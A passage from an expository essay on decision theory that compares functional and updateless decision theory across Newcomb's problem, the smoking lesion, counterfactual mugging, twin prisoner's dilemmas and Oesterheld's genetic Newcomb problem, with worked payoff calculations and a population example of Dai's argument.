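The right-hand column is the same in both rows because the smoke-lovers' procedure does not control her body if she has no lesion. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. If p is 50% and q is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

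A causalist puts the gain at the full $1,000, since she imagines her body smoking whichever procedure controls it. The factor p does not change the verdict here, but it can in other cases. A commenter on Demski's post argued against CDT with a case in which a smoke-loving robot that follows CDT abstains and misses the 10 it would have gained by smoking. On the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the lesion, the smoke-lovers' output does not affect robots of the other kind, which abstain. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and abstaining is worth 0, so a smoke-lover that follows FDT smokes and gets the 10.

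Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that it is contrived to make agents choose without knowing their own desires. They also think the lesion problem misinforms an evidentialist about other people, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. But FDT's verdict depends on little of this. It requires that there be no arrow from the procedure to the cancer, and they leave that arrow out because a lesion does not model the agent or reason about what she will do.

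### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky also distinguished the two problems with an argument that a causalist can accept without adding mathematical facts to her causal graph. He imagines that people have acquired a capacity for sticking to diets, so that once they resolve to do something, they do it with no chance to reconsider. Before the predictor examines her, a causalist who expects to face Newcomb's problem should resolve to one-box, because her resolution will cause the predictor to fill the box. If she expects to face the chewing-gum problem, she has no reason to resolve to abstain, because no resolution affects whether she carries CGTA.

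With a 99% accurate predictor, resolving to take only one box in Newcomb's problem raises an agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. In the smoking lesion problem, someone who loves smoking would lose the equivalent of $1,000 by resolving not to smoke, and her chance of cancer would not change.

The test shows that the agent can causally influence the contents of the opaque box at some point, but can never influence the lesion. A graph that begins when she chooses leaves this out. So the test meets Nozick's challenge to name a difference between the cases, in terms that causalists already use.

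Even if the agent should commit to one-boxing before the prediction, it does not follow that she should one-box afterwards. In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), Burgess divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gains its information. He thinks she should commit herself to one-boxing in the first stage, but that the evidence clearly supports two-boxing in the second. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), he compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays people tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant but harmless poison tomorrow. By tomorrow the money has already been paid, so they have no reason left to drink the poison. Burgess concludes that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

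Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise to get from the test to one-boxing, namely that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They defend it by pointing out that agents who behave this way tend to get rich, and that by CDT's own standards, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind. Burgess and the causalist James Joyce accept that CDT has this consequence and see nothing irrational in it. A causalist can therefore agree that predictors differ from lesions and still take both boxes.

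The test also assumes that she can commit early enough to change what the predictor examines. In the genetic problem she never can, because her DNA was fixed before she could commit to anything. If the predictor was always going to check this gene, she has no more reason to commit to one-boxing than to commit to giving up gum.

However, the precommitment test detects only dependence that a commitment can exploit causally, so failing it does not prove that subjunctive dependence is absent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Once the two are apart, a causalist gains nothing by binding herself to cooperate, since this has no effect on her twin. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares count the twins' choices as depending on the same function.

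### The genetic problem with a fixed gene

Suppose the predictor would check the same stretch of DNA whatever anyone chose. An FDT agent's graph then has an arrow from her procedure's output to her act but none from that output to her DNA, so the box is equally likely to be full whichever output she supposes. She therefore two-boxes for the extra $1,000, as a causalist would. If the gene sometimes compels her to act regardless of her reasoning, the expected gain from two-boxing falls to $1,000 times the probability that her procedure controls her act, but two-boxing is still better.

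Oesterheld expected this in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, the post that introduced the genetic problem. He presumed that followers of Yudkowsky's earlier theory would two-box along with the causalists, because the predictor does not simulate anyone. *Did EDT get it right all along?* reports that a majority on LessWrong, including Yudkowsky, seem to favour two-boxing in medical Newcomb problems, though the post argues for one-boxing.

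A small change to the story reverses FDT's verdict. Suppose the gene makes its carriers reason in a particular way, and the predictor, on finding the gene, works out what that reasoning leads them to choose. It leaves the box empty only if they would two-box. The predictor still examines only DNA, which the agent still cannot alter, but its response to finding the gene now depends on the output of the procedure she is running. If it predicts that output correctly 99% of the time, each option has the same expected value as in Newcomb's problem, and she one-boxes.

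The agent may not know which kind of predictor she faces. Let r be the probability that it follows the reasoning through, and 1 − r the probability that it merely looks for the gene. One-boxing gives up $1,000 either way. It raises the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points if the predictor follows the reasoning, and not at all if it doesn't. If she includes this uncertainty in her graph, she one-boxes when

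r × $980,000 > $1,000,

which means when r is above about 0.102%. FDT is supposed to separate predictors from lesions, but with these payoffs an agent who is 99.8% sure that the predictor is lesion-like should still one-box. The threshold is nearly as demanding as the one that the tickle defence had to meet.

The fixed-gene case is also not a good test of whether FDT agents do better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they do only for problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour. They concede that a predictor who scanned someone's brain and penalised her for following CDT would treat her unfairly. A predictor that penalises carriers of a gene, whatever they choose, could be called unfair for the same reason.

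### Genes and source code

Commenters on Oesterheld's post disagreed about whether checking a gene is like examining a program. One saw no difference, and imagined being the predictor for deterministic programs that cannot read their own source code. The commenter would fill the box for each program whose code will lead it to one-box, so reading the code would be the same as looking for the gene. The programs would still have to work out what to do, and those that one-boxed would get the million.

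Another commenter answered with an example in which every program's source code contains a constant called TMP3. Programs in which it is true tend to one-box, and programs in which it is false tend to two-box. The predictor looks only at TMP3. A program that discovered its own value of TMP3 could two-box without changing that value, so it should two-box. By contrast, a predictor that examines the whole code and proves that a program will one-box has to take into account everything the program will consider, including any wish to prove the prediction wrong. The commenter admitted not being sure enough of this argument to rule out one-boxing in practice.

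The same commenter also used the photic sneeze reflex, an inherited tendency to sneeze in bright light. A predictor gives $1,000,000 to people who have the gene for this reflex, makes everyone stare at a bright light, and separately pays $1,000 to those who do not sneeze. Anyone who can hold back a sneeze should do so, even if carriers find it harder. If the gene makes sneezing unavoidable, it is pointless to ask whether one should sneeze.

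The first commenter replied by assuming a perfect correlation. Someone who found that she had the one-boxing gene might decide to two-box, but she would then reconsider or feel a sudden overwhelming desire to one-box. The critic thought that if such an outside force intervened, she would not be making the decision at all. This exchange leaves open the case of a gene that works through her reasoning, where FDT's verdict is hardest to settle.

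Another comment argued that a choice can logically influence whether "this person one-boxes" is true, and therefore a prediction of it, but not whether the person has a gene. The defender of one-boxing objected that if the correlation is perfect, one-boxing logically implies having the one-boxing gene. That is correct, but an FDT agent also needs the choice and the gene to depend on a common function. If we know that the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are the same colour, then one being pink implies that the other is pink, even though their colours do not depend on a common function.

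A more useful question is whether the predictor has to work out what the procedure does or can simply look something up. One reply in the thread connects this with the halting problem, which is proven to have no general method for determining, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Predicting arbitrary source code runs into that limit, whereas a predictor can always check for a gene. The same exchange distinguishes two ways a predictor might identify a two-boxing gene. The genetic problem differs from Newcomb's if the predictor has the equivalent of a textbook that lists the sequence, but the two problems are alike if it has analysed the reasoning that the gene produces and found that it leads to two-boxing.

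Oesterheld's description fits the textbook better because the researchers in it found the gene by comparing people's DNA with their choices. That gives an FDT agent a reason to leave the arrow out, as long as the predictor's choice of gene does not depend on what those people chose.

### Where the arrows come from

Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for settling disputes like this one, and their formula takes the graph as given. Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but they know of no comparable account for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Experiments are also harder to design, because a researcher can make some people chew gum and others abstain, but she cannot make a mathematical function take a different value to see what else changes. This hardly matters for calculators,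 because we know what they compute. But if a gene inclines people towards a style of reasoning, two followers of FDT could agree on every figure in the study and still draw different graphs.

Some functional decision theorists hope to do without the graph by conditioning on the procedure's output instead of intervening on it. This would require probabilities conditional on logically impossible outputs, which nobody has yet defined. Conditioning might also bring back the verdict that FDT was meant to avoid. If carriers tend to run procedures that output "two-box", then an agent who learns that her procedure does so gains evidence about her genes, and she is again reasoning like an evidentialist.

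Impossible outputs are a problem for the original rule too. A procedure that outputs "one-box" on certain inputs does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Asking what would follow if it output "two-box" is like asking what would follow if the sum were different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists, and they consider this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

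The agent could try to avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure, which is at least possible. But the predictor is forecasting the procedure she actually uses. To make the forecast match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual procedure as though it behaved like the substitute, which requires the same impossible supposition.

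Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They say mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting their behavior and taking that into account. Causalists face a similar difficulty in a deterministic world, where an agent can physically perform only one act but must still imagine performing others.

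The mathematical comparison is of limited help because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be nearly certain that her procedure outputs "one-box" and must still suppose that it does not. The comparison with determinism is better, but a different act in a deterministic world would only break a law of nature or change an earlier fact, without contradicting arithmetic.

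Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent did the same, anything would follow from a false output. Supposing that her procedure outputs "two-box" when it does not would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains $1,000,000, so she could not compare her options. If she blocks some of these inferences, her probabilities become incoherent, because she is certain of basic arithmetic and also of something it rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT as it does to CDT. This incoherence would undercut their claim, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

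He also asks how much else should change when the agent supposes a different output. If FDT recommends one act in this problem and another in a second problem, she needs to know whether she can suppose that the first recommendation had changed while the second stayed the same. If she can't, she may choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the problem she faces, which may be false but is possible. This would work well enough in Newcomb's problem, since a reliable predictor would probably have noticed what kind of agent she was. The genetic problem is harder, because people may be of the two-boxing kind partly because of their genes. An agent who supposes that she is of that kind still has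 to decide whether to suppose that her genes are different too.

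## Updateless decision theory and agents who share a procedure

Functional decision theory needs a graph of what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not use such a graph. An agent using UDT considers different ways her procedure could behave, works out what else would be true in each case, and compares the results.

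Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in a forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August and notes that it does not yet use the term "updateless". Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his timeless theory soon, and tried to assemble an alternative from ideas already circulating on LessWrong. A later comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* gives the original motive as anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to believe or do when one doesn't know which of several observers one is.

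### The formula

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return some output. Telling it to run S doesn't help, because the question is what S should be. Dai therefore asks what difference it makes if S returns one output on X rather than another.

Any program that calls S as a subroutine receives S's output, and so does any program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine. A subroutine can also match S partially, by agreeing with it on only some inputs or by returning only the first bit of its output. Dai treats the physical world as a program that contains S, possibly in several places. Each place where something carries out S is an instance of S, and the relationship between what the instances do is a logical correlation.

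In its later form, the theory tells the agent to choose the policy π with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × V(w, π),

where the sum runs over all the worlds w that she considers possible. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make. Each w describes a world completely except for what her procedure does in it, and P(w) is the probability she gave that world before observing anything. V(w, π) is the amount she ends up with in w if every instance of her procedure there follows π. If she isn't sure what would follow, V is an average over the possibilities. Having found the best policy, π*, she observes x and performs the act π*(x).

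*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes the same quantity as a sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over complete histories E, where f is the policy, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E supposing the agent implements f. M combines the agent's uncertainty about which world she is in with her uncertainty about what follows from f. The calculation doesn't depend on any input, so an agent who remembers its result never needs to repeat it.

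Two worlds are enough to model Newcomb's problem, one in which the predictor correctly predicts the output of the agent's procedure (probability 0.99) and one in which it makes a mistake. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under FDT.

Dai's formula does not specify how to obtain M or V, which is a large gap. An agent who has not finished calculating does not know everything that follows from her output, so Dai gives her a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. He describes how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* still treats a robust theory of such uncertainty as essential to a full formalisation.

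The formula combines two ideas that are easily confused, though an agent could follow either without the other. The first is that the agent chooses for every instance of her procedure at once. The second is that she keeps using her prior probabilities after she has observed something.

### Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

In Yudkowsky and Soares's case of the psychological twins, two agents know that they reason in the same way. The case illustrates choosing for every instance of a shared decision procedure. One twin's payoffs are as follows.

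| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full opaque box. A causalist defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. A follower of UDT notices that she and her twin use the same procedure, so they will both cooperate or both defect. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Her refusal to condition on observations doesn't affect this choice, because she has no observation to condition on.

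The twins need not be perfect. Let s be the probability that the other player uses the same procedure, and suppose that otherwise his choice has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if he shares her procedure and costs her $1,000 if he doesn't. She should cooperate if

s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

that is, if s is greater than 0.1%. With stakes this unequal, a small chance of sharing a procedure is enough. That makes it important to know how an agent could estimate s. A program with access to its own source code can at least state the question precisely. Human beings have no such access, and the theory doesn't tell them how to decide whether a stranger's reasoning is an instance of their own.

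A comment under Dai's post describes a harder case. Two people each design an AI, and the two AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect, it seems they should program their AIs to defect, even if this requires an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. Both AIs may be good reasoners, but that alone does not mean they share a decision procedure.

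### Keeping the prior after an observation

Dai uses counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier in 2009, to show what it means not to condition on observations. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after heads. In Dai's version, she begins with $100.

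| Policy on seeing heads | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for the money. An agent who conditions on this looks only at the "Heads" column and keeps her $100. An agent who follows UDT still gives each column half the weight, so she pays. The predictor does not need to be very accurate. If a policy of paying raises the probability that the predictor forecasts payment by d, the policy is worthwhile when 0.5 × $10,000 × d exceeds 0.5 × $100, so d only has to exceed 1 percentage point.

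In LessWrong's account, the predictor first makes a copy of the agent to study and later reveals the result of a coin toss. The account compares what agents would do at different moments, assuming that they think their decision is correlated with the predictor's simulation and do not suspect that they are the simulation.

| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies her | Pay | Pay | Pay |
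| After the copying, before she sees the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After she sees heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

In the middle row, nobody has learned anything about the coin. The causalist refuses to pay because she can no longer causally affect the copy, while the evidentialist takes her correlation with the copy into account and pays. Once the evidentialist sees heads, she rules out the worlds in which the coin landed tails and so loses her reason for paying. An agent who pays in every row has to choose for all her instances and keep her prior instead of updating on the coin.

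An agent who keeps her prior can still use evidence. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. What she states after drawing a red ball first affects her score only in sequences that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. Under the best policy she therefore states 4/9, as a Bayesian would after conditioning. Conditioning and not conditioning lead to different choices when what happens in a world where she doesn't make an observation depends on what she would do if she made it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the payment after tails depends on what she would do after heads.

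*Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless attitude as "You're all your copies at once." The agent acts as though she were each of her copies until she learns which one she is, and even then she keeps to the policy that was best for all of them together. This can seem perverse, because the agent who has seen heads knows she will never receive the $10,000, yet she pays for the sake of a world she knows to be unreal, or at least not hers. Defenders reply that she would have wanted to commit herself to paying. Burgess's view of Newcomb's problem suggests an objection to this reply, since he holds that a reason to make a commitment can lapse once its benefit is no longer obtainable.

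### Two labelled copies

Under Dai's original rule, an agent that received input X considered what would follow from each possible output and returned the one with the best consequences. Dai assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall policy, but in February 2010 found a case in which they don't.

A predictor copies the agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

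Logical correlation alone does not get the two copies the money, whatever copy 1 assumes its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then look equally good, so copy 1 may as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A.

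The repair is to set the number aside for a moment and compare complete policies.

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and pick, say, the third row. Each then looks up its own number in that row, and they choose different letters. LessWrong writers call the original rule UDT 1.0 and the repaired one UDT 1.1.

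A possible defense of the original rule is that some agents who follow it would succeed. If both copies are convinced that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, whatever the other does, each will choose correctly. But this defense simply assumes the beliefs that lead to the correct answers. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, which adapts UDT to anthropic problems, uses the term "self-confirming linkings" for beliefs about how one's decision relates to other agents' decisions that are true if the agents hold them.

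Such beliefs can also produce a bad outcome that confirms them. In LessWrong's example, someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers her $10 or $20. She gets the amount she chooses only if a simulation of her, shown the opposite result, chooses the same amount. Let t be the probability she assigns to the simulation choosing $10. Under UDT 1.0, choosing $10 is worth $10 × t and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − t), so she chooses $10 if t is above two thirds. The simulation may have the same belief and also choose $10, which makes her belief correct. Under UDT 1.1, she compares policies and always chooses $20.

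Policies matter for the genetic problem because the people involved do not all have the same information. The study's participants had not read its results, but the agent facing the predictor has. A policy specifies what to do in both situations.

Comparing policies works when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. The hope was that agents who differ in these respects could still reach a good and fair joint outcome by taking logical correlations into account. The labelled copies made Dai doubt that this is possible in general, because correlation was too weak even for an agent to coordinate with her own copy.

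### Which multiverse is real

In the discussion of Oesterheld's problem, Dai described UDT in terms of two types of "mathematical multiverse", one in which UDT agents one-box and one in which they two-box. Only one type is real, in the sense of being logically consistent, and a UDT agent gets to choose which.

The language goes back to Dai's first post, which suggests that a general decision theory should by default allow for Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent who accepts this hypothesis has preferences about all of mathematics, or at least about the parts that depend on her procedure and she can reason about. One can use the language without accepting the hypothesis by treating the worlds in a multiverse only as the possibilities to which the agent gives prior weight.

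Only one multiverse is consistent because her procedure, like a sum, can have only one result. But she doesn't know her output until she has worked it out. She considers what would be true if it were "one-box" and if it were "two-box", then returns whichever she prefers, and this comparison determines which multiverse was consistent all along.

She still chooses in the sense that a chess program does, even though the program's code and the position already determine its move. The program has to evaluate moves it will not make, and it would play worse if it skipped them on the grounds that its move was inevitable. "Choosing" a multiverse just means doing such an evaluation when more than one's own act depends on the result.

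The phrase also doesn't imply that anything travels into the past. Suppose the predictor works through the agent's procedure on Monday and she carries it out on Tuesday. In the one-boxing multiverse, the predictor gets the answer "one-box" on Monday and fills the box, and on Tuesday she leaves the $1,000. In the two-boxing multiverse, the predictor gets "two-box" on Monday and leaves the box empty, and on Tuesday she takes both. Within each multiverse, every cause comes before its effects. The two multiverses differ in what her procedure returns, which is a mathematical fact with no date.

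Each multiverse contains many worlds, and her procedure returns the same policy in all of them. To compare the multiverses, she has to count how well the policy does in every world, including those where the predictor checked a different gene.

### Looking for proofs

One line of research replaces the mathematical intuition with formal proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post from 2011 that credits the basic idea to Nesov and its own writer, describes an agent A inside a world program U, with access to the source code of both. The agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. It uses the oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The agent then proceeds in three steps:

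1. If the system proves that A will not take some act a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a payoff u for which the system proves "if A does a, the payoff is u". If some act has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the code of U is enough to prove that one-boxing implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and two-boxing a payoff of $1,000. The agent one-boxes, unless a rival proof leads it to choose otherwise.

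Rival proofs are a danger because in ordinary logic "if A does a, the payoff is u" is true for any u whenever A does not do a. If the agent will two-box, for example, it is true that if it one-boxes, the payoff is $42. The first step, known as playing chicken with the universe, deals with this. Suppose the system proved both that one-boxing implies a payoff of $1,000,000 and that it implies a payoff of $42. Since the payoff cannot be both, the system would then prove that the agent does not one-box. The first step would make the agent one-box immediately, so that theorem would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot contain both proofs.

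*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows what can happen without this protection. An agent chooses between act 1, which pays 5, and another act, which pays 10, by relying on a proof that a search program finds. Let X be the statement that the agent gets 5 if it takes act 1 and at most 5 if it doesn't. If the program finds a proof of X, the agent takes act 1 and gets 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its condition is false. So if X is provable, X is true, and the formal system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove X itself. The program finds this valid proof, and the agent takes act 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

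The successful result for Newcomb's problem also holds in a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. In comments on the oracle model, contributors considered agents with different algorithms moderately difficult to handle and agents with different payoffs very difficult.

The proof-based agent can disagree with an FDT agent about medical cases, because its choice depends on which conditionals it can prove, not on why they are true. Suppose the description of the genetic problem includes the exact law that everyone with the gene two-boxes and everyone without it one-boxes. If the agent may use this law as an axiom, it can prove that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,000, so it one-boxes. An FDT agent two-boxes, because her causal graph has no arrow from her procedure to her DNA. A comment on *Did EDT get it right all along?* gives the proof-based argument for a related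 case in which the choice and the money are certain to match.

The answer depends on how the problem is written. If the world program specifies which gene is present and fills the box accordingly, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it two-boxes. If the correlation is only 99%, the agent cannot prove any exact payoff and fails at step 2. Oesterheld's own statistics cause a similar failure. Even if they held as strict laws, guaranteeing one-boxers a full box, two-boxing would have no single provable payoff, because most but not all two-boxers carry the gene.

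### UDT, FDT and evidential theory over policies

Like a UDT agent, an FDT agent doesn't condition on her observations. She uses them to identify which output of her procedure to vary. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem that has two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the $1,000,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see both boxes full compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. An FDT agent varies what her procedure returns on seeing both boxes full, and takes into account that this also affects whether she sees them full. If she would take both boxes on finding the million missing, leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,010 and taking it is worth $11,000 under both FDT and UDT.

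| Theory | What the agent varies | Role of the observation x | How she works out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act | She conditions on x | Conditional probability |
| FDT over acts | Her procedure's output on x | It picks out which output to vary | A graph of dependence |
| FDT over policies | Her procedure's whole policy | She looks up the act for x | A graph of dependence |
| UDT 1.1 | Her procedure's whole policy | She looks up the act for x | Logical consequences |
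| EDT over policies | The policy she follows | She looks up the act for x | Conditional probability from the prior |

The policy version of FDT, which its authors prefer, differs from the act version in some dilemmas with several agents, such as Dai's labelled copies. It differs from UDT in the last column of the table. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Soares says that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs and wants something closer to evidential conditioning, applied to a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logic.

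This makes UDT close to an evidential theory that evaluates policies from the prior. LessWrong presents UDT 1.0 as EDT without the conditioning on observations. Removing that step corrects some of EDT's worst recommendations. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an evidentialist pays.

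Let t be the prior probability of termites. On average, a policy of paying costs t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs t × $1,000,000. Refusing is cheaper because the policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. An evidentialist who chose her policy in advance would therefore refuse, as followers of CDT and FDT do.

The calculation for the homeowner works because her policy is no evidence about termites, but in the medical cases a policy is evidence about the gene. A gene that disposes people to two-box makes them more likely to follow a two-boxing policy, so learning that someone follows one is evidence about her DNA even before she has observed anything. With a 99% correlation, an evidentialist who chooses among policies therefore one-boxes, as an ordinary evidentialist does. UDT avoids this verdict only if supposing, as a matter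 of mathematics, that a procedure returns "two-box" is different from learning that one is the sort of person who two-boxes. *Did EDT get it right all along?* lists Dai among the two-boxers in medical Newcomb problems, so he evidently thinks the two are different.

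## How a policy can change which gene the predictor selects

Dai favours two-boxing in the standard medical problems, but he thinks a UDT agent may have good reason to one-box in the genetic problem. In his view, the answer depends on how the predictor chooses which gene to check. If it looks for a gene that two-boxers tend to have, the gene it selects depends on who two-boxes, and UDT agents may be a large share of the two-boxers.

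### Dai's argument

Dai gave the argument in the comments on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. It has five steps:

1. All UDT agents carry out the same procedure, so in any given situation either all of them two-box or all of them one-box.
2. If they one-box, only two kinds of gene go with two-boxing. Some compel people to take both boxes whatever they have concluded, and others lead people to use a different procedure, unconnected with UDT, that recommends two-boxing.
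3. If they two-box, genes that dispose people to follow UDT go with two-boxing too.
4. Suppose the predictor checks the commonest gene that goes with two-boxing, and that a gene for UDT would be the commonest if UDT agents two-boxed. The predictor then checks the UDT gene if they two-box and some other gene if they one-box.
5. So UDT agents get $1,000 each if they two-box and $1,000,000 each if they one-box. They should one-box.

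The argument works even though each person's DNA is fixed, because which sequence is most common among two-boxers depends on what many people choose. In Dai's terms, a person deciding whether to one-box is comparing a multiverse in which UDT agents one-box with one in which they two-box. The researchers find different genes in the two multiverses, but her choice does not alter a finished study in either.

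An FDT agent can represent the same argument in her graph. Arrows run from the output of her procedure to the choices of everyone in the study who uses it. Causal arrows then run from those choices to the statistics, and on to the predictor's choice of gene and the contents of the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal links as subjunctive dependence too, so the whole path counts in FDT. This path was missing from the graph with a fixed gene.

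A commenter on Oesterheld's post found that the reasoning seems to undermine itself. Suppose an agent becomes sure that people with her procedure one-box. Then her gene isn't the two-boxing gene, so her opaque box is full and she may as well take the other $1,000 too. But if her procedure provably two-boxes, her gene is the two-boxing gene and her opaque box is empty. The commenter leaned towards one-boxing, because an agent who settles what her procedure returns also settles which kind of gene she has. This seems right if the rest of Dai's argument is. When she supposes that her procedure returns "two-box", she cannot assume that the opaque box is still full. It is full in the one-boxing case only because the predictor checks a gene other than hers.

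*Did EDT get it right all along?* restates Dai's argument in a stronger form. If the predictor runs a study to find out which genes correlate with which decision procedures, UDT agents can commit to one-boxing and so ensure that all their genes correlate with one-boxing. Their genes then serve as an indirect "simulation" of UDT. This is slightly too strong, because UDT agents share most of their genes with other people. If 50 UDT agents and 150 compulsive two-boxers have a gene for red hair, most people with the gene will two-box whatever the UDT agents do. If the predictor selected that gene, those 50 agents would find their boxes empty whatever they chose.

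### A population of 1,000

Dai gave no figures, but an invented population of 1,000 people illustrates the argument. Of these, 300 follow UDT and carry gene U. Another 200 carry gene K, which compels them to take both boxes. The remaining 500 have neither gene and one-box. Everyone takes part in the study, then plays for money and makes the same choice again. The predictor checks for the gene that is most common among the two-boxers and leaves the opaque box empty for everyone who has it.

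| | UDT agents two-box | UDT agents one-box |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers with gene U | 300 | 0 |
| Two-boxers with gene K | 200 | 200 |
| Gene the predictor checks | U | K |
| Each UDT agent gets | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each carrier of K gets | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Each of the others gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Full boxes | 700 | 800 |

Oesterheld's description of the study, that most two-boxers share a gene one-boxers lack, fits both columns. If UDT agents two-box, 60% of two-boxers have gene U and no one-boxer does. If they one-box, every two-boxer has gene K and no one-boxer does. An agent who hears only this description cannot tell which column applies.

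Dai mentions two advantages of one-boxing: more boxes are full, and UDT agents in particular get the money. Both hold here, although the carriers of K each lose $1,000,000. One-boxing can have the second advantage without the first if we drop Oesterheld's stipulation that no one-boxer has the gene. Suppose that 150 of the other one-boxers also carry K, but it has no effect on them. If UDT agents one-box, the predictor checks K and leaves 350 boxes empty, compared with 300 if they two-box. A UDT agent who wants money for herself still one-boxes, but one who cares equally about everybody's winnings two-boxes.

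The result also depends on how many UDT agents there are. If there are only 150, and ordinary one-boxers take the other 150 places, K is the most common gene among two-boxers whether the UDT agents one-box or two-box, so the predictor fills their boxes either way. They get $1,001,000 each by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing, so they should two-box. A predictor that chose the gene giving the most correct predictions would behave in the same way. With 300 UDT agents who two-box, checking U gives 800 correct predictions out of 1,000 and checking K gives 700. With 150, checking U gives 800 and checking K gives 850.

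More precisely, the right choice depends on how many UDT agents share the same gene. Suppose there are 300 UDT agents, but three different genes each lead 100 of them to follow UDT. Although all 300 follow the same procedure, the predictor counts genes, so none of the three genes can overtake K and all 300 agents should two-box.

The example also assumes that the study's subjects and the person now facing the predictor are in the same position. If UDT agents could tell the study from the game that follows, their best policy would be to one-box in the study and two-box in the game. The predictor would check K, and each of them would leave with $1,001,000. Dai's conclusion therefore requires the study to include people who share the agent's procedure and had the same information when they chose.

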